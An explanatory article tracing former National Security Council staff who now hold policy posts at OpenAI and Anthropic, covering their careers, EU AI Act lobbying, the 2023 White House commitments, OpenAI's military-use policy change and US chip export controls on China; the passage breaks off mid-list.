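# National Security Council veterans in policy posts at OpenAI and Anthropic

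## Who moved from the National Security Council to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the leading American developers of artificial intelligence. Both have hired former National Security Council (NSC) staff to deal with governments. The NSC is the White House office that coordinates foreign, defence and security policy across US departments. Six of the best-known hires are Anna Makanju, Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, who went to OpenAI, and Michael Sellitto, Tarun Chhabra and Sarah Heck, who went to Anthropic. They served under Presidents Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and Sellitto also under Donald Trump. Less prominent hires include Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee. Moves between government and the industries it oversees are known as the "revolving door".

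The council is a committee of the president, the vice president and the heads of the main security departments. Its staff does the daily work under the national security adviser. The staff calls the departments together, drafts options for the president and checks that the departments carry out the president's decisions. A director, the ordinary working rank, covers one country or subject, such as Russia or cybersecurity, and is often on loan from another department. A senior director runs a group of directors and usually also holds the White House rank of special assistant to the president. The next rank up is deputy assistant to the president, which is one below the national security adviser's rank. Makanju, Sellitto and Heck were directors. Baker was a senior director and Chhabra rose to deputy assistant to the president, so only those two of the five had run part of the staff.

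A policy or global affairs team at an AI company meets officials, follows bills, writes position papers and answers governments' questions about the company's models. In one job advertisement, OpenAI seeks someone to represent it before governors' and mayors' offices, draft policy briefs and track what states are doing on security. In another, OpenAI places its National Security Policy team inside Global Affairs and seeks someone to manage its part in the government's testing of models for cyber abilities. Some policy work is lobbying in the strict sense. Anthropic's federal affairs team includes registered lobbyists from both parties, according to Axios's *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*. Government partnerships are related work with a commercial side. Mulligan told UCLA School of Law, in *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), that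 on a given day she might design guardrails, structure agreements with the Defense Department or negotiate their terms. People with "national security" in their titles may therefore do quite different work, from arguing for a law to closing a contract.

| Person | Government roles | Jobs in between | Joined | Titles at the company | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Makanju | Pentagon; NSC director for Russia; adviser to Vice President Biden (all in the Obama years) | SpaceX; Facebook from 2018 | OpenAI, 2021 | Head of public policy; vice president of global affairs; vice president of global impact | Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy, OpenAI Foundation, since April 2026 |
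| Katrina Mulligan | NSC staff under Obama; Justice Department; intelligence director's office; Pentagon and Army under Biden | Center for American Progress, before her Biden-era posts | OpenAI, 2024 | Several, all in national security or federal partnerships | Head of national security policy and partnerships (March 2026) |
| Sasha Baker | Pentagon under Obama; NSC senior director for strategic planning, 2021–22; Pentagon policy office from 2022 | Visiting fellow, University of Pennsylvania, 2024–25 | OpenAI, by April 2026 | Head of national security policy | The same (September 2026) |
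| Michael Sellitto | State Department; NSC director for cybersecurity policy, 2015–18 | Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | Anthropic, by December 2023 | Head of geopolitics and security; head of global affairs | Head of international policy |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC director of strategic planning under Obama; NSC technology coordinator under Biden, 2021–25 | Brookings and Georgetown, between the two administrations | Anthropic, by May 2025 | Head of national security policy | The same |
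| Sarah Heck | State Department; NSC director for global engagement under Obama | Stripe; adviser to the Obama Foundation | Anthropic, by mid-2025 | Top government relations post from 2025 | Head of public policy since March 2026 |

### The three at OpenAI

Makanju trained as a lawyer and clerked at international criminal tribunals before working as an organiser on Obama's first presidential campaign. Stanford Law School's alumna profile, *Anna Makanju*, describes her later career. She went to the Pentagon to work on the states of the former Yugoslavia and became chief of staff for European and NATO policy. She then took the Russia post at the NSC, advised on policy at the United Nations, and joined Biden's vice-presidential staff, where her work included the Cyprus peace process and the war in Ukraine. After the change of administration in 2017, she worked at SpaceX on widening access to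 Starlink, its satellite internet service. In 2018 she moved to Facebook, which wanted policies on election interference and content regulation. OpenAI hired her as head of public policy three years later, after she had spent about four years in technology companies and eight in government.

By 2023 Makanju was vice president of global affairs, a job that the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju* describes as leading OpenAI's policy and engagement strategy. She later became vice president of global impact, which the Stanford profile, now out of date, still lists as her current post. Bret Taylor chairs the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, he announced that Makanju would join the Foundation in mid-April 2026 as Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy, where she would help charities and other nonprofit groups use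 AI. Fortune (2026) covered the announcement on 25 March. Makanju launched her programme on 13 August 2026 in the OpenAI Foundation's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, with a $100 million commitment to a health coalition that will first try to double hepatitis C cure rates in four states. The programme works alongside state health departments, but it provides grants and technical help, and she no longer runs the company's dealings with governments.

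Mulligan worked mostly in the security departments. Earlier, she had been Obama's paralegal and the first person he hired for his Senate campaign. Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan* lists more than 15 years of senior work at the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the intelligence community and the NSC staff, but doesn't give her rank at the NSC. She also became acting vice president for national security at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Under Biden she was second in command of the Pentagon office for special operations, then chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth.

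Accounts conflict on when she joined OpenAI. The Washington Times (2025) wrote in June that she had joined "last year", meaning 2024. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, wrote in its account of a conference talk that she joined when ChatGPT was barely six months old, which would be mid-2023. But the same account says GPT-4 came out after she joined, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the account cannot be right as told. The better date is 2024, though the month is unclear.

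Her titles have varied too. The Washington Times called her head of federal partnerships, and ClearanceJobs called her director of national security partnerships. Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan* lists her as leading national security for OpenAI for Government, the company's public-sector business. In March 2026 UCLA School of Law described her as the first head of national security policy and partnerships, while The Information, reporting on that year's Pentagon dispute, called her the national security partnerships chief. All of these descriptions involve working with the government as a customer and partner. She told UCLA that she moved to OpenAI because she thought the decade's most important national security decisions would happen "not in government but at AI companies".

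Baker is the more senior former official of the two and arrived later. She entered the civil service at the White House budget office, according to her speaker's biography in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the programme for a cybersecurity event. She became deputy chief of staff to Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, advised Senator Elizabeth Warren on national security, and was deputy policy director of Warren's 2020 presidential campaign. She ran strategic planning at the NSC in 2021 and 2022. The Senate confirmed her as deputy under secretary of defence for policy in February 2022, and she later served as acting under secretary, the head of the Pentagon's policy office.

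After leaving the Pentagon, Sasha Baker was a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House in the 2024–25 academic year (Perry World House, *Sasha Baker*). She was at OpenAI by April 2026, when Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) quoted her as head of national security policy. She therefore most likely joined between mid-2025 and April 2026. She still had the title on 22 September, when Capelouto (2026) covered her remarks in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*. Her team is part of Global Affairs, so on paper she is closer than Mulligan to the people who set OpenAI's policy positions.

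### The three at Anthropic

Sellitto fits the label "Obama and Biden official" least well, because he worked on the NSC staff from 2015 to 2018, under Obama and then Trump. He worked on international cybersecurity policy, and *Michael Sellitto*, his biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, credits him with promoting an international framework for strategic stability in cyberspace. He had earlier been special assistant to deputy secretaries of state William Burns and Antony Blinken. After the White House, he became founding deputy director and first staff member of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). He therefore came to Anthropic with more background in AI policy than Makanju or Heck had before their moves.

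Sellitto was at Anthropic by December 2023, when a conference biography, SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), listed him as head of geopolitics and security. CNAS lists him as head of global affairs, and the Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto* gives his current title, head of international policy. The last change narrows the title from all of the company's outside relations to those abroad. It is harder to tell whether his duties also narrowed, since titles at fast-growing companies change for many reasons.

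Heck led policy on global entrepreneurship and youth demographics as the NSC's director for global engagement, according to *Sarah Heck*, published by Amigos de las Américas, a youth exchange organisation for which she was once country director in Paraguay. She had earlier worked on public diplomacy and countering violent extremism at the State Department. After the NSC, she ran the entrepreneurship programme at Stripe, the payments company. In mid-2025, when she was already on Anthropic's staff, the company nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job but called off the hire and promoted her instead, The Information reported. In March 2026 she succeeded Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, as head of public policy, reporting to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic was then tripling its policy team and opening a permanent Washington office.

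Chhabra came directly from a central role in the Biden administration's technology policy. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he coordinated technology competition with China from 2021 to 2025, including work on export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. He began that period as a senior director at the NSC and rose to deputy assistant to the president, according to the Wikipedia article *Tarun Chhabra*. Under Obama, he had been a director of strategic planning at the NSC and had also written speeches for the secretary of defence. Between the two administrations he worked at the Brookings Institution and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre with a strong interest in AI and China.

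Anthropic had hired Tarun Chhabra by 30 May 2025, when Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that White House officials had complained about his hiring. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* called him a recent recruit and described a colleague who joined in March as "already in situ". If that gossip column's wording is precise, he arrived between March and May. In February 2026, USCC's *Tarun Chhabra*, a biography for the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, still listed him as head of national security policy at Anthropic, and also as a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford.

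### Who holds the top policy posts now

None of the six leads global affairs at either company today. Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He is in charge of policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. Anthropic appointed him in early August 2026, according to the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). He gave up his seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, to take the job. He reports to Daniela Amodei, as Heck did in March, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

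Anthropic's account of Cuéllar's career lists no post on the NSC staff. His job in the Obama White House concerned regulatory policy and public safety. His security experience includes serving on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and co-chairing a task force on nuclear proliferation.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is a political strategist whose background is in campaigns and communications, not on the NSC staff. He worked in Bill Clinton's White House as a lawyer and for Vice President Al Gore as press secretary, and later ran policy at Airbnb. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed him in the OpenAI role in late November. Ann O'Leary joined OpenAI in January 2026 as vice president of global policy, a new position. *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy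 Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), from Jenner & Block, the law firm she left, mentions work in the White House, in Congress and as chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom of California, but no NSC post. She had also advised Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026).

### Officials often grouped with them

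Press accounts of "Biden people" at AI companies tend to group together staff from different White House offices. Elizabeth Kelly, who joined Anthropic in March 2025 as head of beneficial deployments, had been a special assistant to the president at the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy and is separate from the NSC. Accounts can also conflict about which party someone worked for. Albergotti named Benjamin Merkel, a legislative analyst at Anthropic, among staff who had worked for Republicans, while The Daily Beast identified him as Biden's liaison to the Senate.

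Ben Buchanan served on the NSC staff as director for technology and national security, then became White House special adviser for AI. CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event, confirms the order of these posts. His tie to Anthropic was looser than Chhabra's. He has not run its policy teams, and in 2025 both Albergotti and The Daily Beast described him as an adviser to the company. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan* lists his main job as assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University.

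OpenAI has also recruited from other parts of the security establishment and from the Trump administration. Caroline Zier, its lead for national security strategic initiatives, was deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Axios, *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, as a senior counsellor. Its September hires for state policy work included a former chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House (Axios, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, 2026). Paul Nakasone, a retired general who has been on OpenAI's board since June 2024, once ran the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency separate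 from the NSC.

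## First contacts with governments under Makanju and Sellitto, 2021 to 2024

OpenAI was showing its models to American officials well before it released ChatGPT. In 2021, the year Makanju joined, the company sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show lawmakers DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In a podcast interview at Davos (World Economic Forum, 2024), Makanju described a demonstration of her own but did not say who watched it. She asked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whether the America COMPETES Act, a very long bill, mentioned a game played with sticks on grass, and it replied that the bill mentioned the diameter of golf clubs.

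### The Senate hearing and the world tour

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, these occasional briefings became a campaign led by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In January 2023 he previewed GPT-4 at an off-the-record breakfast with members of Congress. By June he had discussed AI with at least 100 members, Vice President Kamala Harris and several cabinet secretaries. Makanju's team at the time consisted of five policy experts. "We don't want this to be like previous technological revolutions," she told The New York Times, adding that Altman had long thought it better to meet regulators early.

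On 15 May Altman showed ChatGPT to 60 House members over dinner and had it write a bill naming a post office after one of the hosts. The next morning he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and proposed a new federal agency to license the most powerful AI systems, set safety standards and revoke the licences of companies that broke those standards. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, said other witnesses came with talking points but Altman was "having a conversation". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, thought it too early to praise the company much.

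It is hard to tell how much of this was Makanju's work. *Anna Adeola Makanju* (Gouverneur, 2024), a short magazine profile, credits her as instrumental in helping Altman answer Congress's questions but doesn't describe what she did. It also quotes Michael McFaul, a former Obama adviser, who called her OpenAI's "de facto Minister of Foreign Affairs". That description suits the 17-city tour of 2023 better than the hearing. Altman met the French president, the British prime minister and the head of the European Commission, and Makanju travelled with him for talks with heads of state. She found the work remarkably similar to her earlier government jobs. She said every leader wanted both the benefits of AI and some guardrails, but they differed in which they put first.

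### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

By then OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union for a year. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task, would count as high-risk by default. In September the company followed up with a seven-page white paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in Time magazine, made the white paper public after freedom of information requests.

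OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that people could put the model to high-risk uses. It asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that could pass for human work, arguing that a separate rule on labelling AI content would be enough. It also wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first, and it sought exemptions for minor uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting a job description or exam questions that a person then checks.

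The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of this. It did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, dropped the disputed amendment, and exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. It did put some lighter duties on the makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category.

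The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, keeps the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, and doesn't treat a general-purpose model as high-risk merely because someone could misuse it. But it imposes more duties on the companies that make such models. All of them must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk classification it feared, but took on duties that weren't in the Commission's original proposal of 2021.

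Critics thought OpenAI's private position differed from its public one. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft had since changed a great deal, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Altman's remarks in May 2023 also hurt OpenAI's case. He said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, then said it had no plans to leave.

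Altman's request that the Senate license the most powerful systems did not strictly contradict the white paper, which was about whether GPT-3 and similar models belonged in the high-risk category. Leufer had a stronger objection. OpenAI had described its safety measures at length and called them "industry-leading", but offered them as a reason for lighter rules rather than as a legal minimum for everyone. It is unclear how much the paper changed the law, because Microsoft and Google were lobbying for much the same outcome. Makanju ran OpenAI's public policy throughout, but Perrigo's article doesn't mention her.

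OpenAI's position on European regulation has changed little since. In its economic blueprint for the EU, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that it was the first US developer to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the AI Act, and called for continued "regulatory simplification".

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The United States had no comparable law, so the Biden administration asked companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic signed eight of them, together with Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft.

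Two of the eight promises were about safety. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming. The tests were to cover help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's ability to copy itself, and harms to society such as discrimination. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments.

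On security, the companies would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who has the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The companies would limit access to staff who needed the weights for their jobs and watch for insider threats. They would also reward outsiders who found and reported flaws.

The other four concerned public trust. The companies promised to develop watermarks or other ways of marking AI-made sound and images, to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, to prioritize research on bias and privacy, and to build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

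Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The commitments were to last until laws on the same subjects came into force, and they provided for no inspector or penalties. Outsiders could check whether a company had published a report on a new model, but they had little way to judge whether it had spent enough on protecting the model's weights, and the text set no minimum for that spending.

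Five days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Makanju explained its purpose at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Companies constantly talked about "responsible deployment", she said, but "no one knows what that means practically", and governments that met the companies one at a time couldn't tell what any of them was doing. She denied that the forum was a way of avoiding regulation: "I don't think anyone should trust companies to self-regulate." She thought the forum would help governments decide where to set legal thresholds, because the companies knew most about their own models.

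### What Makanju argued for

In her Davos interview, Makanju said she most wanted a global agreement on catastrophic risk, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Altman had often used the same comparison. Under her proposal, countries that adopted the guardrails would get something in return, perhaps computing power or models tailored to their needs. She pointed out that the Cold War powers had agreed on nuclear inspections, and noted China's interest in the United Nations' work on AI, but admitted that the talks were not "very advanced". Licensing, the best-known proposal from the Senate hearing, didn't come up in the interview.

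Makanju preferred to leave the rules to existing agencies for everything short of catastrophe. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden had told each federal department to deal with AI in its own field, and she thought that sensible. She called it "remarkable" that so many countries could agree on something as complex as the EU's AI law, but said she was still waiting to see the details.

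Critics suspected that OpenAI's proposals would protect OpenAI. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that licensing and testing could favour established companies, and that Altman was "a stakeholder" as well as an expert. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, made a similar point on the podcast that carried Makanju's interview. He said that big firms with 100-person legal teams can meet almost any rule, while newcomers can't. Makanju called this "lose-lose" because companies are accused of dodging responsibility if they oppose regulation and of shutting out competitors if they support it. She said the rules should bind only companies able to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. That would exempt most start-ups, but not a young company trying to build a rival to GPT-4, which is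 the competitor OpenAI had most reason to worry about.

On the same podcast, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted AI companies to publicly assess the effects of deals in countries with poor human rights records before making them, a step Makanju's proposals left out. So far, she said, that discussion had been "completely lacking".

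Makanju's IAEA proposal had included sharing the benefits of AI, and she later spoke more about access to it. At a Semafor conference in April 2024, she said poor broadband coverage was one of her main worries because AI could widen the gap between people with and without good connections. She also wanted governments to use AI themselves, since they are the largest providers of services. Unequal access was again a main subject of her October 2025 interview on I've Got Questions, *AI Is Moving Faster Than Governments Can Think*.

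### The end of the ban on military use

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies. The old text had banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new text banned using the service "to harm yourself or others", gave developing or using weapons as an example, and no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI still banned destroying property and breaking into computer systems. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first brought the change to wide notice two days later. OpenAI's log of changes describes the revision only as "clearer" and "more service-specific".

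Makanju gave a fuller explanation at Davos on 16 January. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she said the old rule was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and that many people thought it ruled out work OpenAI considered worthwhile. Her examples were security tools for open-source software, which OpenAI was developing with the Pentagon, and early talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Asked whether Washington had told OpenAI to limit its work with foreign militaries, she said it had not, but that the company was concentrating on American agencies (Stars and Stripes, 2024). She added that OpenAI had always thought democracies should "be in the lead" on AI.

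Makanju's account was franker than the official one because it made clear that OpenAI had changed the rule to allow military customers. The company had joined a Pentagon cybersecurity contest the previous August, while the ban was still in place. Makanju explained the new wording publicly, but it isn't publicly known who decided on it.

Critics worried less about cybersecurity than about the other uses the new text allowed. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided weapons in the narrow sense. She thought that distinction "disingenuous" because command and control systems are part of what makes a weapon work. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said the company had replaced a plain ban with a standard based on what the law permits. When The Intercept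 asked whether the "harm" rule covered all military use, OpenAI's spokesperson declined to say and repeated the list of forbidden acts.

The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), still forbids developing, buying or using weapons. It requires the company's approval for national security work and lets OpenAI exempt chosen partners from some of its rules. The Pentagon disputes of 2026 raised Suchman's question about where weapons end and military support begins again, on a much larger scale.

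### Sellitto's work at Anthropic

Michael Sellitto has a far thinner public record. According to his biography for SCAI, a conference on AI held in Singapore in December 2023, he studied how AI affects national competitiveness, international relations and international security. He sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, and CNAS lists him in its AI Leadership Forum, alongside academics, consultants and the AI chief of Leidos, a defence contractor. These posts put him among companies and security experts who discuss common standards, but they don't show what he argued for there.

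His CNAS page lists three press items. Two are about a 2023 contest in Las Vegas in which hackers tried to make chatbots break their rules, the kind of outside testing that the White House commitments encouraged. The third is *Pacing AI without Washington*. All three have headlines like those of news stories, so they may quote him rather than be written by him. No testimony or consultation response in his own name from 2023 or later has become well known.

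Other people spoke for Anthropic at the most prominent events. Jack Clark addressed the UN Security Council in July 2023. A week later Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman that the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chips to model weights, and set up a system for testing and auditing new models. That month Anthropic also published advice on protecting weights, including that no one person should be able to access them alone. These company positions fit Sellitto's background in cybersecurity, but nothing public shows how far he shaped them.

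Government testing was only an idea when Amodei testified, but it soon became part of Anthropic's international work. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments and leading companies backed official tests of new models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were among 16 companies that promised to publish the level of risk at which they would hold a model back. That August, both companies agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results in November.

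Such testing still depends on the company's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Five weeks later it opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Sellitto now heads international policy, which covers both matters, but his part in either decision is not known.

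## Chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

Tarun Chhabra has worked to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, first at the White House and then at Anthropic. AI models need a great deal of computing power, or "compute", and most of it comes from specialised chips that American companies design.

### Chhabra's part in the Biden controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, announced the main restrictions on 7 October 2022. The restrictions blocked Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. They also covered chip design software, chipmaking machines and critical components for those machines, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

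Chhabra had explained the thinking a week earlier in an interview transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said it made no sense to restrict a technology that China could copy overnight or buy from a company in another country. Chipmaking machines were a good target because they are extremely hard to copy, but other countries made some of them, so allies had to join in. For decades the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but Chhabra said it now had to "extend absolute advantage".

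The most important ally was the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. China already couldn't buy those, and the Biden administration wanted to stop sales of some older machines too. It had been pressing the Netherlands and Japan since well before October, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China’s Access*. Chhabra and Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, were due to travel to the Netherlands for talks that November, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. Biden raised the matter with both countries' prime ministers in January 2023, according to Fortune (2023). In March the Dutch trade minister announced controls on deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before ASML's best, and three weeks later Japan announced limits on 23 types of equipment, The Diplomat (2023)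 reported.

Export controls don't stop an American investor from putting money and expertise into a Chinese chip company. Chhabra described this gap at Brookings, saying that experienced investors speed up a company's work and attract other money. He wanted narrow rules with clear limits, and he wanted investors to report their deals because the government knew too little about them. Biden signed an executive order on such investments in August 2023. The resulting rules, in force since January 2025, ban some American investments in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI and require investors to report others.

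The AI diffusion rule came a week before Biden left office. It required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country, with exceptions by tier. Eighteen close allies could buy fairly freely, most other countries could buy limited numbers, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

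According to his Aspen Security Forum biography, Chhabra led the development of policy on export controls and on inbound and outbound investment, along with the related diplomacy. The biography doesn't mention the diffusion rule. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips as a civil servant under Biden, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the administration spent a year discussing that rule. Chhabra was the NSC's technology coordinator at the time, so he very probably took part, but it is unclear how much of the rule was his work.

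### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic supported strict chip controls before it hired Chhabra. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for them in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American investors with a cheap and capable model. In April the company backed the diffusion rule and asked the government to tighten parts of it. Buyers in the middle tier could get up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without a licence, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could split up their orders. It also wanted more money for enforcement. Chhabra's arrival that spring gave the company an experienced advocate for its policy.

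In its March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers but using them to spread American AI. More countries could enter the top tier if they committed to "democratic AI" principles, while China and a few countries aligned with it would stay shut out. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wanted to deny China the best chips, but it said more about winning customers elsewhere and less about policing sales. In August 2025, however, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that his instinct was that chip controls don't work, since people may build their own factories or find other ways round, CNBC reported.

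In September 2025 Anthropic applied the same thinking to its own customers, barring companies anywhere that were majority-owned by entities based in China or another restricted country. It already refused to serve users in China, but Chinese companies had been getting access to Claude through subsidiaries abroad. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded that month, Chhabra called the ban "very much a leadership decision" and referred the interviewer to Amodei's views on China.

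He gave several reasons for it. Chinese security services might benefit from the subsidiaries' access, and Chinese applications built on Claude might compete with American ones worldwide. He also said that heavy use by large customers made it harder to detect distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic gave up revenue by imposing the ban, and said no other frontier company had gone as far. Chhabra later asked Congress to consider similar limits for the whole industry, which would also have taken those customers away from Anthropic's competitors.

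### The argument over selling chips to China

Chhabra's first argument in the ChinaTalk interview was about the Chinese military. He said Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view in 2020, and that it has since been safe to assume any useful commercial technology will reach the army and the intelligence agencies. Chinese cloud companies already serve those agencies, and he saw no reason they would exclude AI from that work.

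Chhabra then argued that selling chips can't keep China dependent. He said China's policy is to "buy it until you can make it", then push out the American supplier, subsidise its own companies and compete for the world market. The first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei had already convinced Beijing that relying on American technology was unwise. He saw "next to no likelihood" of stopping China from building its own chip industry.

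Controls can therefore only delay China, and he thought the next few years were the ones that mattered. Anthropic expected transformative AI within about three years. He said that even someone who gave this a 60 or 70% chance should want to avoid a close race during that period. China had the engineers, electricity and capital, and lacked only the hardware. He judged the controls by asking where China would be without them.

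Nvidia and several Trump officials argued against tight controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that July that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. On this view, programmers who write for Nvidia's chips and software will keep buying them, and Huawei will lose the customers and revenue it needs to improve.

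Both sides accept that China wants its own chips. They disagree about whether American sales slow that effort and how soon AI will become decisive. If Chhabra is right about the three years, delaying China is worth facing a stronger Huawei later. If the important advances take fifteen years, the United States might lose a market and gain a competitor for little benefit. His test also has a weakness, because almost any Chinese success is compatible with the claim that China would have done even better without controls. He conceded that Anthropic had learned to train models on Amazon's chips and that he thought a determined state could stop relying on Nvidia too, which hurts Nvidia's case.

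### The Senate testimony of December 2025

Chhabra made this argument on behalf of Anthropic to a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 2 December 2025. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) divides the rivalry with China into three contests: building the most capable models, getting other countries to use American models, chips and data centres instead of Chinese ones, and putting AI to use in the economy and the armed forces. Chhabra warned that the United States could lose the third contest despite having better models.

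He told the senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He acknowledged that China was ahead in much else. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It trained far more scientists and engineers, and its manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice as large. But the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He took these figures from testimony by Lutnick and by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, both members of the administration he was trying to persuade.

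Chhabra made four recommendations:

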